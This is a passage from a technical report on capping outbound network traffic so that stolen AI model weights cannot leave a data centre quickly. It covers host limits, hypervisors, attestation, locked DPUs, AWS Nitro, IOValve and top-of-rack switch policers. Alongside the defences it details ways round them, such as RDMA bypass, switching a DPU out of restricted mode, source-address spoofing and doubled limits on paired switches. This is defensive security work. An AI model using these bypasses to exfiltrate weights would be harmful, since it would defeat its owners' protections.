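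RDMA, however, needs suitable network cards at both ends and, as *Joyride* (2025) notes, cannot cross the ordinary internet without special gateways. An attacker who used it would mostly be moving the weights to a nearby machine, and would still have to get them out from there. Other kinds of kernel bypass don't have this restriction. DPDK, a toolkit that lets a program control the network card directly, can send ordinary internet packets, although the program usually needs an administrator's permission to use the card.

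*CoRD* (2023) proposes sending each RDMA operation back through the kernel, which adds a constant delay per message but lets the kernel apply simple rules that don't make the sender wait. Linux can already limit how many RDMA connections and memory regions a group of processes creates. This doesn't restrict how much data is sent, since one connection is enough to carry a model, but an owner could set the limit to zero for programs that don't need RDMA. Both measures work against an unprivileged intruder but not against one with root access. Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025) observe in *RoCE BALBOA* that bypassing the operating system also bypasses all its security features, and they argue for putting the missing features in the network card.

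### A hypervisor beneath the inference server

A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines on a physical machine. If the inference software runs in a virtual machine, an attacker can have root there without having any rights over the hypervisor. Suppose the hypervisor limits the virtual machine's virtual network card to 1 MB per second. The cap still holds if the attacker deletes every rule inside the virtual machine, which makes it more secure than any limit set there.

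A limit enforced by the hypervisor works only if the traffic passes through the hypervisor. For speed, operators often attach the physical network card, or a slice of it, directly to the virtual machine. Lou and colleagues find that with SR-IOV, the usual method, both the setup and the data of RDMA bypass the hypervisor completely. Wang and colleagues exclude such machines from their design because they offer no point of enforcement. Some research systems route the setup through the hypervisor again but still let the data go directly to the card.

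An owner could get around this with two networks. Customer traffic would use a slow virtual card under the hypervisor's cap, and RDMA would use a fast card wired only to the other servers running the same copy of the model. The fast network must then have no route to the outside, which the hypervisor cannot guarantee.

The cap also depends on the barrier between the virtual machine and the hypervisor. Public advisories occasionally report flaws that let an attacker escape the virtual machine. After an escape, the attacker may be able to control the hypervisor's limiter, just as root controls the kernel's. The virtual machine and hypervisor also share a processor and memory chips. Spectre, a family of processor flaws published in 2018, can sometimes let programs read data across such boundaries, and in a Rowhammer attack, heavy use of one part of a memory chip can change bits in another. An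 attacker who can only read data can't raise the cap directly, but might find a password or key that makes it possible.

A hypervisor could also keep the weights out of the virtual machine that handles customers' requests. A separate, privileged virtual machine would hold the weights and the GPU driver, and the two machines would exchange only tokens, through shared memory. An intruder in the request-handling machine would then have no weights to send unless they escaped it or found a leak. However, the owner would have to move much of the complicated serving software to the privileged machine or rewrite it.

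The main argument for putting the limiter on a separate processor is simplicity. A token bucket takes so little arithmetic that, on a chip that does nothing else, the whole program is short enough for a reviewer to read in full. The program also shares no memory with the attacker. Trusting the hypervisor's limiter means trusting the hypervisor, the virtual devices it provides and a modern processor, all far harder to check. This is a good argument for a simple processor but not for every separate one, since a DPU, for example, has an operating system that its owner must also protect.

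### Signed boot and attestation

Signed boot and attestation might seem to rescue the host's own limits by proving that the server runs the approved software. With signed boot, each stage of the startup checks the owner's signature on the next: the firmware checks the boot loader, and the boot loader checks the kernel. Attestation reports the result to another machine:

1. Each stage computes a fingerprint of the next before starting it and stores the fingerprint in a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software can add to the record but cannot erase it without a restart.
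2. A verifier elsewhere sends the server a random number.
3. The chip signs the record together with that number, so that an attacker cannot reuse an old report.
4. The verifier compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions.

This stops an attacker who has root from installing a kernel without the limiter and restarting the server. The verifier can also hold the key that decrypts the weights and release it only to servers that pass, so a tampered server would be unable to decrypt them.

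However, the fingerprints describe only what the server loaded. An attacker who later exploits the running kernel changes its memory but not the file it was loaded from, so the chip keeps signing the same record and the verifier keeps accepting it. The attacker may not even need to alter any code, since an approved kernel and the approved tool for configuring it are enough to delete the limit. Linux can extend the record to each program as it starts, which may reveal unfamiliar tools but not the misuse of familiar ones or code placed directly in a running program's memory.

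Frequent server restarts remove attackers whose code exists only in memory, but they don't protect the output cap. Once the cap is gone, a theft can finish in seconds, and no restart schedule is that frequent.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest hardware-based attestation as a stronger alternative to trusting a company's own traffic reports. They say it would have to establish that the monitor covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered its figures. Running the limiter in a hardware-protected area of memory, which even root cannot read or change, would help establish that the figures are unaltered. It would not establish that every link is covered, because root still controls the network card and can send packets that bypass the limiter. An owner could also put the weights inside the protected area to keep them from root outside it, but a flaw in the serving software inside would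 expose them again.

### What host limits are still good for

Most excess traffic is unrelated to theft. A faulty program may resend the same data endlessly, or an engineer may point a backup job at the wrong server. Host limits contain such mistakes before the traffic reaches equipment that other servers share. The Linux traffic-control tool can also report when somebody adds or deletes a rule, so an owner who sends these reports to another machine can learn of an accidental change within seconds.

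These limits also work against an intruder who hasn't gained root. Someone who takes over the serving process can usually read the weights, because that process has to use them. If the process has no CAP_NET_ADMIN and no access to RDMA, the kernel's cap still applies, and the intruder must either send the weights slowly or find a second flaw to gain root. Either way, the defender has more chances to notice the intrusion.

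A device outside the server can measure how much traffic leaves, but it usually can't tell which program produced it. The host can attribute bytes to a container, a process or a customer's request. When an outside alarm goes off, investigators may be able to use those records to trace the cause within minutes, for example to a new image feature. If root may be compromised, they should treat the records only as leads.

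Host counts may be most useful when compared with a counter the attacker can't reach. Wang and colleagues do this on a smaller scale. Customers can falsify their usage records, but the kernel keeps its own count, and a difference between the two exposes the tampering. For an output cap, the second counter would sit in a switch or gateway. If a server reports sending 2 GB in a day but the switch counted 60 GB, someone should investigate the other 58 GB even if the server never exceeded its rate limit. Both counters have to include headers and retransmitted packets, or they will differ every day and people will learn to ignore the difference.

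An attacker with root could avoid the mismatch by making the server report 60 GB too. Comparing that figure with the number of answers delivered would then reveal far more traffic than customers could account for. Neither comparison would catch an attacker who hides a little of the weights in each genuine response, because detecting that requires inspecting the text itself.

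## Limits enforced in network cards and DPUs

All traffic a server sends over its network cable goes through its network card, including RDMA traffic, which bypasses the kernel's queues. A limiter in the card can therefore count bytes that the host's own limits miss. Whether the limit still holds against an attacker with root on the server depends on who can configure the card, which depends on how the owner set it up.

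Manufacturers build network cards for speed, and cloud companies sell that speed, so a tight cap exists only if somebody sets one. CoreWeave, which rents out GPU servers, says in its help page *What are the bandwidth limits per instance or public IP* that the only limit on a server's Ethernet bandwidth is the speed of its card.

### Who controls the card

Many ordinary NICs can limit the rate of each queue in hardware, but the driver, the part of the host's kernel that operates the card, sets those limits. Root controls the driver, so root can raise the limits as easily as it can delete a kernel rule. The card's limiter is still useful against an intruder who controls only the serving process, because it also slows RDMA traffic. A hypervisor can also use it to fix the rate of a virtual machine's slice of the card.

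A DPU has its own processor, which can take over these settings from the host. NVIDIA's BlueField cards can work as either kind, and NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three ways to run them.

| Mode | The card's own processor | What root on the host can do to a cap on the card |
|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | Inactive | Change the cap through the driver |
| DPU mode | Controls all traffic | Switch the card to NIC mode, unless the owner has blocked this |
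| Zero Trust mode | Controls all traffic | Nothing, through the interfaces NVIDIA documents |

In NIC mode, a BlueField-3 behaves like one of NVIDIA's ordinary network cards. The card uses less power and performs better in this mode, and the models NVIDIA sells as "SuperNICs" ship in it. A data centre could therefore own hundreds of cards with a separate processor that gives it no protection.

By default, DPU mode does not protect an output cap from someone with administrator access to the host. The card's processor runs its own operating system and a virtual switch, a program that decides what happens to the host's traffic. The host's ordinary network tools cannot change a cap set there. However, NVIDIA classifies this mode as "host-trusted", and the host's administrator can update the card's firmware and change the card to NIC mode. The change takes effect after a reset, and the processor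 that applied the cap then stops running. The card's owner can block the mode change.

Zero Trust mode, which NVIDIA also calls restricted mode, is DPU mode with the host's administrative access removed. NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost*, the manual for the tool that applies the restrictions, lists what a restricted host can no longer do:

- take ownership of the network port;
- read the hardware's traffic counters;
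- use the tracer, a debugging feature;
- use RShim, an interface that gives the host access to the registers of the card's processor;
- write new firmware to the card.

The owner can apply these restrictions individually, so a card may be only partly locked. The basic restriction applies immediately, but closing RShim requires a power cycle, and blocking the tracer, the counters and port ownership requires a firmware reset. If an administrator postpones either step, the host keeps the access that step would remove. The card's own processor can list the restrictions on every attached host, so operators can check a whole fleet automatically.

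The host cannot undo the lock, but an administrator logged in to the card's operating system can remove it with one command, and the card's own management controller can remove it after a power cycle. A locked DPU is therefore only as secure as its administrators' accounts.

### A packet's route through a locked DPU

Suppose an owner has locked the DPU and set a token bucket of 1 MB per second with a depth of 100 KB. An answer to a customer then leaves the server as follows.

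1. The serving software hands the text to the host's kernel, which builds packets and puts them in a queue in the host's memory. The driver notifies the card over PCIe, the bus that connects cards to the main board.
2. The card copies the packets out of the host's memory.
3. The packets enter the card's embedded switch, a piece of hardware controlled by the card's processor. The first packet of a new connection goes to that processor, where the virtual switch decides whether the server may contact the destination.
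4. If it may, the virtual switch writes a rule into the embedded switch, and later packets of the same connection skip the processor. NVIDIA calls this the fast path.
5. The token bucket counts each packet, headers included, and the card drops or delays those that exceed the limit.
6. The remaining packets go out on the cable.

The fast path could let traffic skip the limiter, as kernel bypass does on the host. A limiter running as a program on the card's processor would count only the first packet of each connection. The owner has to either put the limit in the embedded switch's rules or send every packet through the processor. The processor could easily handle every packet at 1 MB per second, but it would struggle with fast traffic between servers.

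All the server's outgoing connections also have to share one bucket. If the virtual switch gave each connection its own bucket, a thief could multiply the allowance by opening more connections.

An attacker with root still controls everything up to the point where the card copies the packets. They can choose the packets' contents, headers, sizes and timing, reset the host's side of the connection, or flood the card with new connections to keep its processor busy, but none of these actions adds tokens to the bucket. They can also send RDMA traffic, but it goes through the same embedded switch and counts towards the same limit.

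When the card starts, it blocks the host's network access until the virtual switch has loaded its default rules, then enables traffic automatically. The cap needs to be among those default rules. If the owner's software adds it later, the host is briefly unlimited, and at 400 gigabits per second it could send 1 TB in 20 seconds.

A DPU can also apply the cap only to packets that leave the group of servers running one copy of the model. The card lets traffic to a fixed list of partner servers through at full speed and caps everything else. The host cannot change this list. An attacker could still copy weights to the partners at full speed, but each partner has the same small cap on traffic leaving the group, so the owner should set the caps by dividing the group's total allowance among its servers.

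### AWS Nitro

Amazon Web Services (AWS) builds a similar separation into its servers with a system called Nitro. AWS describes the Nitro Cards as hardware that controls the server and handles its input and output independently of the main board, its processors and its memory. The Nitro Card for networking applies customers' firewall rules, routing and rate limits.

AWS needs this separation because it rents machines to strangers. On a bare-metal server, the customer has root on the operating system with no hypervisor underneath, which is the position of the attacker considered here. *Security benefits of the Nitro architecture*, a summary by the consultancy Xebia, explains that only the Nitro components connect directly to the AWS network, while virtual machines and bare-metal servers do not. A separate security chip protects the server's firmware against unauthorised changes, so a customer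 cannot leave altered firmware behind for the next customer.

AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the Nitro cards as logically isolated and physically separate from the host's main board, though they typically share its enclosure, power supply and PCIe connection. The boundary between the cards and the main board is therefore inside the server, as it is with a BlueField.

Where a server does have a hypervisor, commands travel in only one direction. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the hypervisor contains no networking software. It waits for commands from the Nitro Controller, the card that manages the server, and never starts a communication itself. Any attempt to do so would indicate a flaw or a break-in, and AWS says its service would raise an alarm. The owner of a locked DPU could do something similar. A healthy inference server has no reason to ask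 its card for a firmware update or a change of mode, so if the card can report such requests, they are worth an alarm even though the card refuses them.

Nitro is good evidence that network cards can enforce limits on a very large scale, although most of the public information about its security comes from AWS. It is weaker evidence for output caps, because its limits are set to the bandwidth customers pay for, which is very high on a GPU server. To use them against theft, an AI company would need AWS to let it set a very low limit, and would then have to protect the account that could raise it.

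AWS owns the cards. In slides for a confidential-computing conference, AWS (2026) says that nobody has a way to log in to a Nitro host. That removes one way to tamper with the server, but AWS can still change the system's software. Xebia notes that AWS can update the Nitro components with barely any effect on running virtual machines. Customers therefore rely on AWS to control its update process.

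### IOValve

The most complete public design for containing a compromised server with a DPU is *IOValve*, from Microsoft Research. Lee, Drean and colleagues (2025) designed it to let companies process secret data on rented cloud machines without trusting the software that processes it. They consider flaws in machine-learning software almost certain because it has so many fast-changing components.

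They assume an attacker stronger than root on one server, who may control everything on the host and the cloud provider's own software, including its network switches. They trust the provider's hardware and physical security, arguing that a large cloud company would lose too much by cheating its customers and that few of its employees can physically reach any particular machine. They also trust the DPU's firmware and the program they run on it, which the customer can verify by attestation. They aim only to keep the data secret, not to stop an attacker from corrupting or halting a computation.

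The design makes four demands on the hardware.

- The DPU must be the server's only network device.
- It must be able to ignore administrative commands from the host.
- It must be able to reset the host and reinstall its operating system.
- Only one customer may use it at a time.

Lee and colleagues met the first demand by leaving the main board's network ports unplugged, and the second with BlueField's Zero Trust mode. For the third, they ran a cable from the DPU's management port to the server's BMC port, so that the DPU could control the BMC. This wiring also helps enforce an output cap, because it removes the BMC's independent route to the network.

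A standard DPU gives the host a network interface and processes whatever the host sends through it. IOValve hides the network hardware completely, and the DPU collects the data itself:

1. Software on the host writes outgoing data into a fixed area of the host's own memory.
2. At regular intervals, the DPU checks that area and copies any new data into its own memory. The host cannot access the DPU's memory.
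3. Also at regular intervals, the DPU encrypts one message of a fixed size and sends it. If there is too little data, it pads the message, and if there is none, it sends a dummy message.
4. The receiving DPU decrypts the message, discards any dummy data, and copies the rest into the memory of its own host.

Each DPU accepts traffic only from machines whose keys the customer installed at the start, and keeps its connections open until shutdown. An observer on the network therefore sees a steady stream of identical-looking encrypted messages, whether the host is working or idle. The host cannot affect a message's size, destination or timing, so it should be unable to signal through them.

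### Testing for covert channels

The host and the DPU still share some hardware. If the host could slow the DPU's transmissions by overloading a shared component, it could encode data in the delays. Lee and colleagues identified two such components, the host's memory and the PCIe switch inside the DPU. They overloaded each one and measured whether the delay of small RDMA transfers changed, repeating every measurement 1,000 times.

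| Condition | Transfer using host memory | Transfer using DPU memory (IOValve) |
|---|---|---|
| No overload | 6.06 microseconds | 7.04 microseconds |
| Host memory overloaded | 8.75 microseconds (+44%) | 7.09 microseconds |
| PCIe overloaded | +20% | +0.85% |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic compares the full distributions of timings. It is 0 when two sets of measurements are distributed identically and 1 when they don't overlap. Transfers using host memory scored 1 and 0.997, so a listener could tell almost perfectly whether the host was creating congestion. The IOValve transfers scored 0.069 for the memory test and 0.09 for PCIe.

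Lee and colleagues conclude that IOValve is robust against both channels. Both scores are low, but they exceed about 0.061, a level that two identical distributions would exceed only one time in twenty with 1,000 measurements on each side. A tiny signal may remain, or conditions may have drifted between runs. The tests left out the part of IOValve that sends at fixed intervals, because its delays would have hidden the effect, so the finished system should leak less than these scores suggest. But the tests cover only two ways of creating congestion.

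A slow covert channel that remains after defenses are in place matters much less for model weights than for short secrets. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, estimates that leaking a 70-billion-parameter model at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years. At that rate, a 1 TB model would take about fifty years and a 256-bit encryption key a twentieth of a second. The owner of a cap can tolerate slow covert channels as long as the server does not hold keys or passwords that would let an attacker remove the cap.

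### What IOValve costs

Lee and colleagues tested IOValve on two servers, each with a BlueField-3 and one older GPU, connected by a 100 Gb/s cable. They compared it with Nvidia's standard communication library, which sends data directly from the host's memory.

| Task | Cost of using IOValve |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) | 2.1 to 4.1% more time |
| Batch inference with Llama 3 8B, best batch size | 1.4% fewer tokens per second |
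| Batch inference, other batch sizes from 1 to 50 prompts | 0.2 to 8.5% fewer tokens per second |
| Training and fine-tuning a molecular simulation model | 3.4 and 5.1% more time |
| Raw network throughput | 16.8 to 39.1% lower |

The real tasks lost only a modest amount of performance despite the large drop in raw throughput because slow GPUs spend most of their time computing and leave the network idle. Newer GPUs would finish computing sooner and wait for the network more often. The batch inference test was also far from a production service, since it split a small model between two GPUs, generated at most 50 tokens per prompt, and turned off the key-value cache, which normally saves a model from reprocessing the whole text for every new token. The 1.4 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what a large modern service would lose.

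Small exchanges between servers slowed down much more. With the larger of two message sizes, exchanges under about 2 MB were up to several times slower than with the standard library, because IOValve pads each message to 256 KB. The smaller size reduced padding but raised other overheads. Lee and colleagues could have let the DPU choose among several sizes, but the choice would then carry information.

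A cap on output alone would avoid most of this overhead. The traffic in the tests was mainly data that servers exchanged while computing together, and the text sent to customers is tiny by comparison. A person reading that text would not notice a few extra microseconds of delay.

### What carries over to an output cap

IOValve protects a customer's data from the company running the network, while an output cap protects a company's weights on a network it usually runs itself. Both assume the host is compromised and put control in a device the host cannot reconfigure. Sending at a fixed rate also limits volume. If the DPU sends one message of U bytes every T seconds, no more than U/T bytes per second can leave over a long period, whatever the host does. The limit works like a token bucket with a depth of one message.

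That limit is useful only if the rate is low. IOValve runs at close to the speed of the link, and sending a 1 TB model at 100 Gb/s would take 80 seconds. Its security comes from encryption and the fixed list of recipients. To cap output at 1 MB per second, an owner could have the DPU send 4 KB every 4 milliseconds. A server generating 5,000 tokens a second produces about 20 tokens in 4 milliseconds, or about 90 bytes of text, which leaves most of the 4 KB for overhead.

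Lee and colleagues say their design is less suitable for chatbots because prompts and responses have unpredictable lengths. Handling them would require larger messages, which waste bandwidth, and the researchers left this case to future work. Their objection applies mainly to a direct link between the DPU and one customer. An inference server could instead send the fixed stream to a gateway inside the data centre, with many customers' answers mixed together, and the gateway could remove the padding before passing the answers on. A stream of 1 MB per second would use about 0.001% of an 800 Gb/s link.

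Constant sending prevents a switch that counts bytes from detecting theft, because a server stealing weights at the full permitted rate looks the same from outside as one with no customers. The DPU therefore has to report separately how much of each message is real data. Padding also defeats shared allowances. A thousand servers sending 1 MB per second around the clock produce 1 GB per second, twenty times the facility cap of 50 MB per second in the earlier example, so the facility would have to count traffic after the gateway removes the padding.

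For a service with uneven demand, a token bucket on a locked DPU is probably a better choice than fixed-rate sending. It limits volume just as well and leaves a rise in traffic visible. Fixed-rate sending makes sense where the owner also fears signals hidden in packet timing.

IOValve also requires a whole physical server because it does not work with virtual machines. Lee and colleagues considered putting the same controls in a separate network device. They rejected this because such devices usually serve many machines, belong to the cloud provider, and have to process whatever packets the host sends, which could create new covert channels. The ownership objection does not apply to an AI company that owns its switches, and a company that cares only about bulk theft can accept some leakage through timing.

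### Amodo's limiter and the DPU's processing power

A newer project has tried DPUs for the simpler job of limiting bandwidth. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that limits the bandwidth of each tray, a removable unit that holds GPUs in a rack. They call the prototype a success and cite it as support for interconnect limits, but give no rate or test results. The prototype was meant to help an outside inspector check what a company is using its chips for.

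Moving the limiter to a DPU addresses the worst weakness of the paper's software-only version, which the paper describes as "trivially spoofable". But it helps less when an inspector is checking a company, because the company may want to cheat and it administers the DPUs. A company protecting its own weights can trust its administrators more, at least against an attacker who starts on the host.

A limit per tray is less effective when one model runs across a whole rack. In some large systems, GPUs in different trays exchange data over a dedicated link that doesn't go through the network cards. An attacker who controls the rack can use that link to spread the weights across the trays, then send them out using every tray's allowance. With 18 trays at 1 MB per second each, sending out 1 TB would take about 15 hours, instead of 11.6 days through a single tray.

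How much a DPU can do with each packet depends on its processor and memory. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* measured this for a related task, fingerprinting every packet so that an inspector can later check the traffic against a record. On a 400 Gb/s BlueField-3, the 16 processor cores could not keep up with the traffic using any of the fingerprinting methods tested. The card's encryption hardware levelled off at about 162 Gb/s because the data had to pass through the card's memory twice. Amodo Design concluded that neither approach was viable at full speed.

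Counting bytes is much easier than fingerprinting them, since the embedded switch only needs each packet's length. The results still limit what an owner can add to a cap. A DPU should easily be able to inspect every byte of a 1 MB per second output stream, but it cannot inspect every byte of the fast traffic between servers that share a model.

### Firmware flaws the host can reach

Locking a DPU removes the host's permission to administer it, but the host still connects to the card over PCIe, writes entries into queues, and tells the card where to find packets. Firmware on the card has to interpret all of this, and a bug in that firmware could let a malicious host crash the card or run its own code there. An attacker who ran code on the card could remove the cap without logging in.

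Card manufacturers publish security bulletins and fixes for their firmware. For an output cap, the most serious flaws are those that let an attacker on the host take control of the card or change its configuration. A flaw that only lets the host crash the card matters if traffic can continue without the limiter. A flaw in the card's management service is more urgent if the host can connect to that service.

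IOValve reduces this exposure by making the connection very simple. The host sees only a device that copies memory, and the DPU reads messages of one size from a fixed set of addresses. The interface has no optional fields, variable lengths or multiple message types for the firmware to misread. An ordinary network interface has far more features, and each needs code that handles input from the host. An owner who wants to keep the normal interface can at least turn off the features that inference doesn't use.

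BlueField also supports attestation, which lets a verifier reject a card with old or altered firmware. As on the host, attestation does little to detect attacks on the running firmware.

Updates also become harder to organise. A locked card does not accept firmware from the host, so the owner has to deliver each update through the card's own processor or its management controller, and often has to restart a server that customers are using. Delaying an update leaves a known flaw open on every server with the same card, because those cards are likely to run the same firmware version.

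### A second computer to protect

A BlueField runs a full Linux operating system, with user accounts, network services and software packages. IOValve's own code for the DPU is just under 2,000 lines, which a careful reviewer could read, but it runs on Ubuntu and NVIDIA's libraries, which are much larger.

Manufacturers encourage customers to run more software on the card. NVIDIA offers a service that runs in a container on the DPU's processor and turns the DPU into a router. It warns that managing DPUs and their services at scale can "become complex and error prone", and its solution is another layer of software, a framework that installs and configures the cards automatically. Whoever controls that framework can probably change the limiter on every card at once.

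Another service, NVIDIA's Argus, has the DPU examine parts of the host's memory for signs of intruders. An attacker with root on the host can disable a security program that runs there, but not one on a locked card, so Argus could detect a break-in before the attacker has sent out many weights. However, the DPU must be able to read the host's memory, which holds the weights at least briefly when the host loads the model. An attacker who takes over the card may therefore be able to read the weights and send them out with no limit.

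That makes a DPU more valuable to an attacker than the host it restrains. In IOValve, the DPU can also reset the server and install a new operating system. The owner can reduce the risk by running only the limiter and the services it needs on the card, and by restricting which parts of the host's memory the card may read. AWS goes further and uses purpose-built firmware on its cards, but few AI companies could design their own chips and firmware.

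### One card for one server

A DPU measures only the traffic of the server it is plugged into. An attacker who controls a thousand servers, each capped at 1 MB per second, could take the weights in 17 minutes while every card reported normal traffic.

DPUs can at least supply the data for a fleet-wide view of traffic. According to a vendor presentation summarised by Tech Field Day, BlueField cards can send a record of every packet to a central collector. The collector can add up the traffic of all servers and find a destination that suddenly receives data from hundreds of them. If the cards are locked, an attacker with root on the hosts can't falsify the records, so they are a good check on the hosts' own reports. But they only describe traffic the cards have already sent, and an alarm that takes a few minutes to reach an engineer would leave little of a 17-minute theft to stop.

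The presentation also describes running the DPU's firewall in a monitoring mode before it blocks anything. An owner could introduce a cap the same way, with the card spending a few weeks only counting the traffic it would have dropped. That would reveal image services or backup jobs that need more than 1 MB per second before the limit interrupts them.

Many GPU servers also have more than one network card. CoreWeave, for example, directs customers who need very high bandwidth to a dedicated network, such as InfiniBand, that is separate from its ordinary Ethernet. Large servers often have a card for each GPU on the fast network and a DPU only on the ordinary one. A cap on that DPU doesn't count data sent through the other cards, so either the fast network must have no route out, or the devices it connects to must also apply a cap.

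## Limits enforced in the top-of-rack switch

The top-of-rack switch is the first device on a packet's route that is connected to the server only by a cable. Unlike a DPU, it has its own case and power supply and no PCIe connection to the host. An attacker with root on the server can send the switch any packets, but ordinary traffic does not change its settings. To lift the cap, the attacker would have to take over the switch through its administration interface.

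The switch counts all bytes that arrive at the physical port where the server's cable plugs in, including RDMA and kernel-bypass traffic, so the count does not depend on anything the server reports. One switch also covers a whole rack, so an owner with 1,000 servers in racks of 20 configures 50 switches instead of 1,000 cards. However, a switch counts only the traffic that crosses it, and the GPUs' fast network and the storage network often run over separate switches.

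### From the server's port to the uplink

Network engineers name traffic directions from the switch's side. Data leaving the server is "ingress" to the switch, so a cap on the server's output is an ingress limit on the server's port. An egress limit on the same port would slow the data the server receives, including model weights.

A specialised chip forwards the traffic without involving the switch's own processor. With a cap in place, it handles a packet as follows.

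1. The packet arrives, say at port 7, and the chip notes the port number.
2. The chip compares the packet's header with an access list, a set of rules that permit or deny packets by source, destination and similar fields.
3. If a rule permits the packet, the chip checks it against the meter for that port or that class of traffic, usually a token bucket.
4. If the bucket has too few tokens, the chip discards the packet, which is the default in Cisco's NX-OS switch software, according to a guide by Inspur.
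5. The chip updates its counters and puts the packet in the queue for the uplink, the cable from the rack to the rest of the data centre. A shaper there can slow the traffic again.

The switch-chip maker Microchip documents the simplest kind of port meter, which applies a rate and a burst size to all packets entering the port. A class meter covers only packets that match chosen criteria. IP Infusion's *Traffic Policing*, a manual for switch software, lists about a dozen fields an owner can match. In Cisco's *QoS*, a reference for automating NX-OS configuration, the classes match a priority label in the packet's header. The sender writes that label, so an attacker with root can choose the class with the highest limit. A cap against theft should therefore cover the whole port, with classes only for narrow exceptions.

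### Access lists

Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describe a typical layout in which an AI gateway receives users' requests and routes them to the inference servers. A server in that layout needs to send its answers only to the gateway, so its access list can be short:

1. Permit packets from the server's own address to the gateway.
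2. Permit packets to the few internal services the server cannot run without, such as the storage that holds the weights.
3. Deny everything else, and count it.

The second rule needs the most care because a server that can write to shared storage could leave the weights there for another machine to collect. The storage should let the server read but not write. The same layout includes data transfer nodes, machines built to move large amounts of data between the data centre and the outside world. An inference server has no reason to contact one. Even a few packets that match the third rule are worth investigating.

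According to NVIDIA's *Netfilter*, switches that run the company's Cumulus Linux apply one list of rules to packets addressed to the switch itself and another to packets passing through it. If the owner put a deny rule in the first list, it would protect the switch's administration interface but would not stop the server from sending the weights to a forbidden address.

### Counters

Juniper's *Overview of Policers*, a guide from another maker of network equipment, says that on some of its QFX data-centre switches every policer automatically counts the packets that exceed its limit. If several rules share a policer, the counter gives only their total, so an owner needs a policer for each port to know which server went over the limit. The QFX5100 and QFX5200 have enough capacity for this, since each supports 1,535 ingress policers and a rack has a few dozen servers at most.

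Egress counters are less dependable. Each egress policer uses two entries in a memory of 1,024, and Juniper notes that the switch may install a policer even when no room is left for its counters. The cap would then work, but its drops would not be counted. On NX-OS, an owner who applies both an egress access list and an egress policer can have statistics for only one. Some counters also include drops unrelated to the limit. A rise in Extreme Networks' policing counter, for instance, may only mean that the network is congested.

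### Can a switch enforce 1 MB per second?

A cap of 1 MB per second is 8 megabits per second, or 0.002 percent of a 400 Gb/s port's capacity. Published settings for several data-centre switches nonetheless go that low.

| Switch software | Rates | Burst size |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco NX-OS, policer (Inspur) | 8 kb/s to 80 Gb/s | 200 milliseconds of traffic by default, or 200 KB at a cap of 1 MB/s |
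| Extreme Networks, policer (Extreme Networks) | 22 kb/s upwards | 1.2 seconds of traffic, or 1.2 MB at a cap of 1 MB/s; 256 MB at most |
| NVIDIA Onyx, shaper (NVIDIA) | steps of 1 Mb/s at the finest | up to 3 GB |
| Juniper EX switches, policer (Juniper) | 40 kb/s to 40 Gb/s | the owner chooses |

At the lowest NX-OS rate limit, 1 KB per second, sending 1 TB would take about 32 years, but a busy server could not work under that limit.

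A switch chip does not always apply the exact rate its owner sets. According to Extreme Networks' *Traffic policer configuration rules for class maps*, its switches round the rate up to the next one the hardware can achieve, and a command displays the value in use. The difference is usually small. Extreme Networks' *QoS rate shaping* gives its shaper's accuracy as plus or minus 3 percent, which could shorten a theft that would take 11.6 days by about eight hours.

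Mistakes in the settings can do much more damage. On NX-OS, the lowest limit an owner can set as a percentage of port speed is 1 percent, which on a 100 Gb/s port is 125 MB per second and lets 1 TB out in a little over two hours. Extreme Networks warns that its switches do not check a limit against the port's speed, so they accept a cap with three extra zeros. On NX-OS, a new limit also disappears at the next restart unless somebody saves it. Copying an example from a manual can also go wrong. One example in Cisco's *QoS* sets a committed rate of 1 Gb/s and a peak rate of 2 Gb/s, and it relabels and forwards the traffic between them.

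Burst sizes of 200 KB or 1.2 MB hardly help an attacker steal a model, but very large ones can. Juniper warns that a policer with a large burst effectively has no bandwidth limit. Juniper's *Example* of policing traffic between two servers sets a burst of 500 MB, which may suit its purpose of keeping a database server from congesting another machine's link. As an output cap on 1,000 inference servers, it would let an attacker who controlled them all send 500 GB, half of a 1 TB model, before any server had to slow down. With Onyx's maximum burst of 3 GB, the attacker could send 3 TB, three times the size of the model.

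A meter that counts packets instead of bytes is a poor choice for an output cap. NVIDIA shows a Cumulus Linux rule that counts packets, with a rate of 400. If a server streams 5,000 tokens a second, each in its own packet, a limit of 400 packets a second would drop most of its text. But a thief could send 3.7 MB a second under the same limit by filling packets of 9,216 bytes, a size many data-centre networks allow.

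### Metering by port and by address

An owner could instead give each server's network address its own meter. But the sender writes the source address into every packet, so an attacker with root can falsify it. One server in a rack of 20 could send 20 MB per second by using its 19 neighbours' addresses as well as its own. The attacker might do even better with an address that no meter covers, because its packets could fall into a default class without a limit. Replies to a false address go to the wrong machine, so a gateway that requires a two-way connection would reject this traffic, but the cap should not depend on that.

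A port meter applies one limit to a physical switch port, regardless of the addresses in the traffic. Extra addresses, connections or virtual machines all share the same allowance, and an attacker without physical access cannot move the cable to another port.

Further into the network, traffic from many servers arrives on one cable, and a device there must tell the servers apart by address. The top-of-rack switch can make those addresses trustworthy by dropping any packet whose source address does not belong to the server assigned to that port, as the first rule of the access list above does. Without that check, an attacker could also make a theft appear to come from a neighbouring server.

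### When one limit becomes two

Many owners connect each server to two switches so that it stays online if one fails. Each switch has its own bucket, so a cap of 1 MB per second on each lets the server send 2 MB per second, and the time to steal 1 TB falls from 11.6 days to 5.8. A pair of Cisco switches can appear to the server as one device, but this does not merge their buckets. *QoS using a shared policer on Nexus devices connected with vPC*, a note on the training site NetworkLessons, warns that a limit shared across such a pair lets through twice the configured rate.

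The same thing can happen inside one switch, because a large switch may divide its ports among several forwarding engines, each with its own bucket. In Juniper's example, a 100 Mb/s policer on a bundle of cables that end at three engines passes 300 Mb/s. On the older QFX3500, according to Juniper, an egress limit of 1 Gb/s can pass 2 Gb/s if it covers ports from both halves of the switch. On some QFX models, three rules that share one 1 Gb/s policer can also let through 3 Gb/s if the switch stores them in separate parts of its memory.

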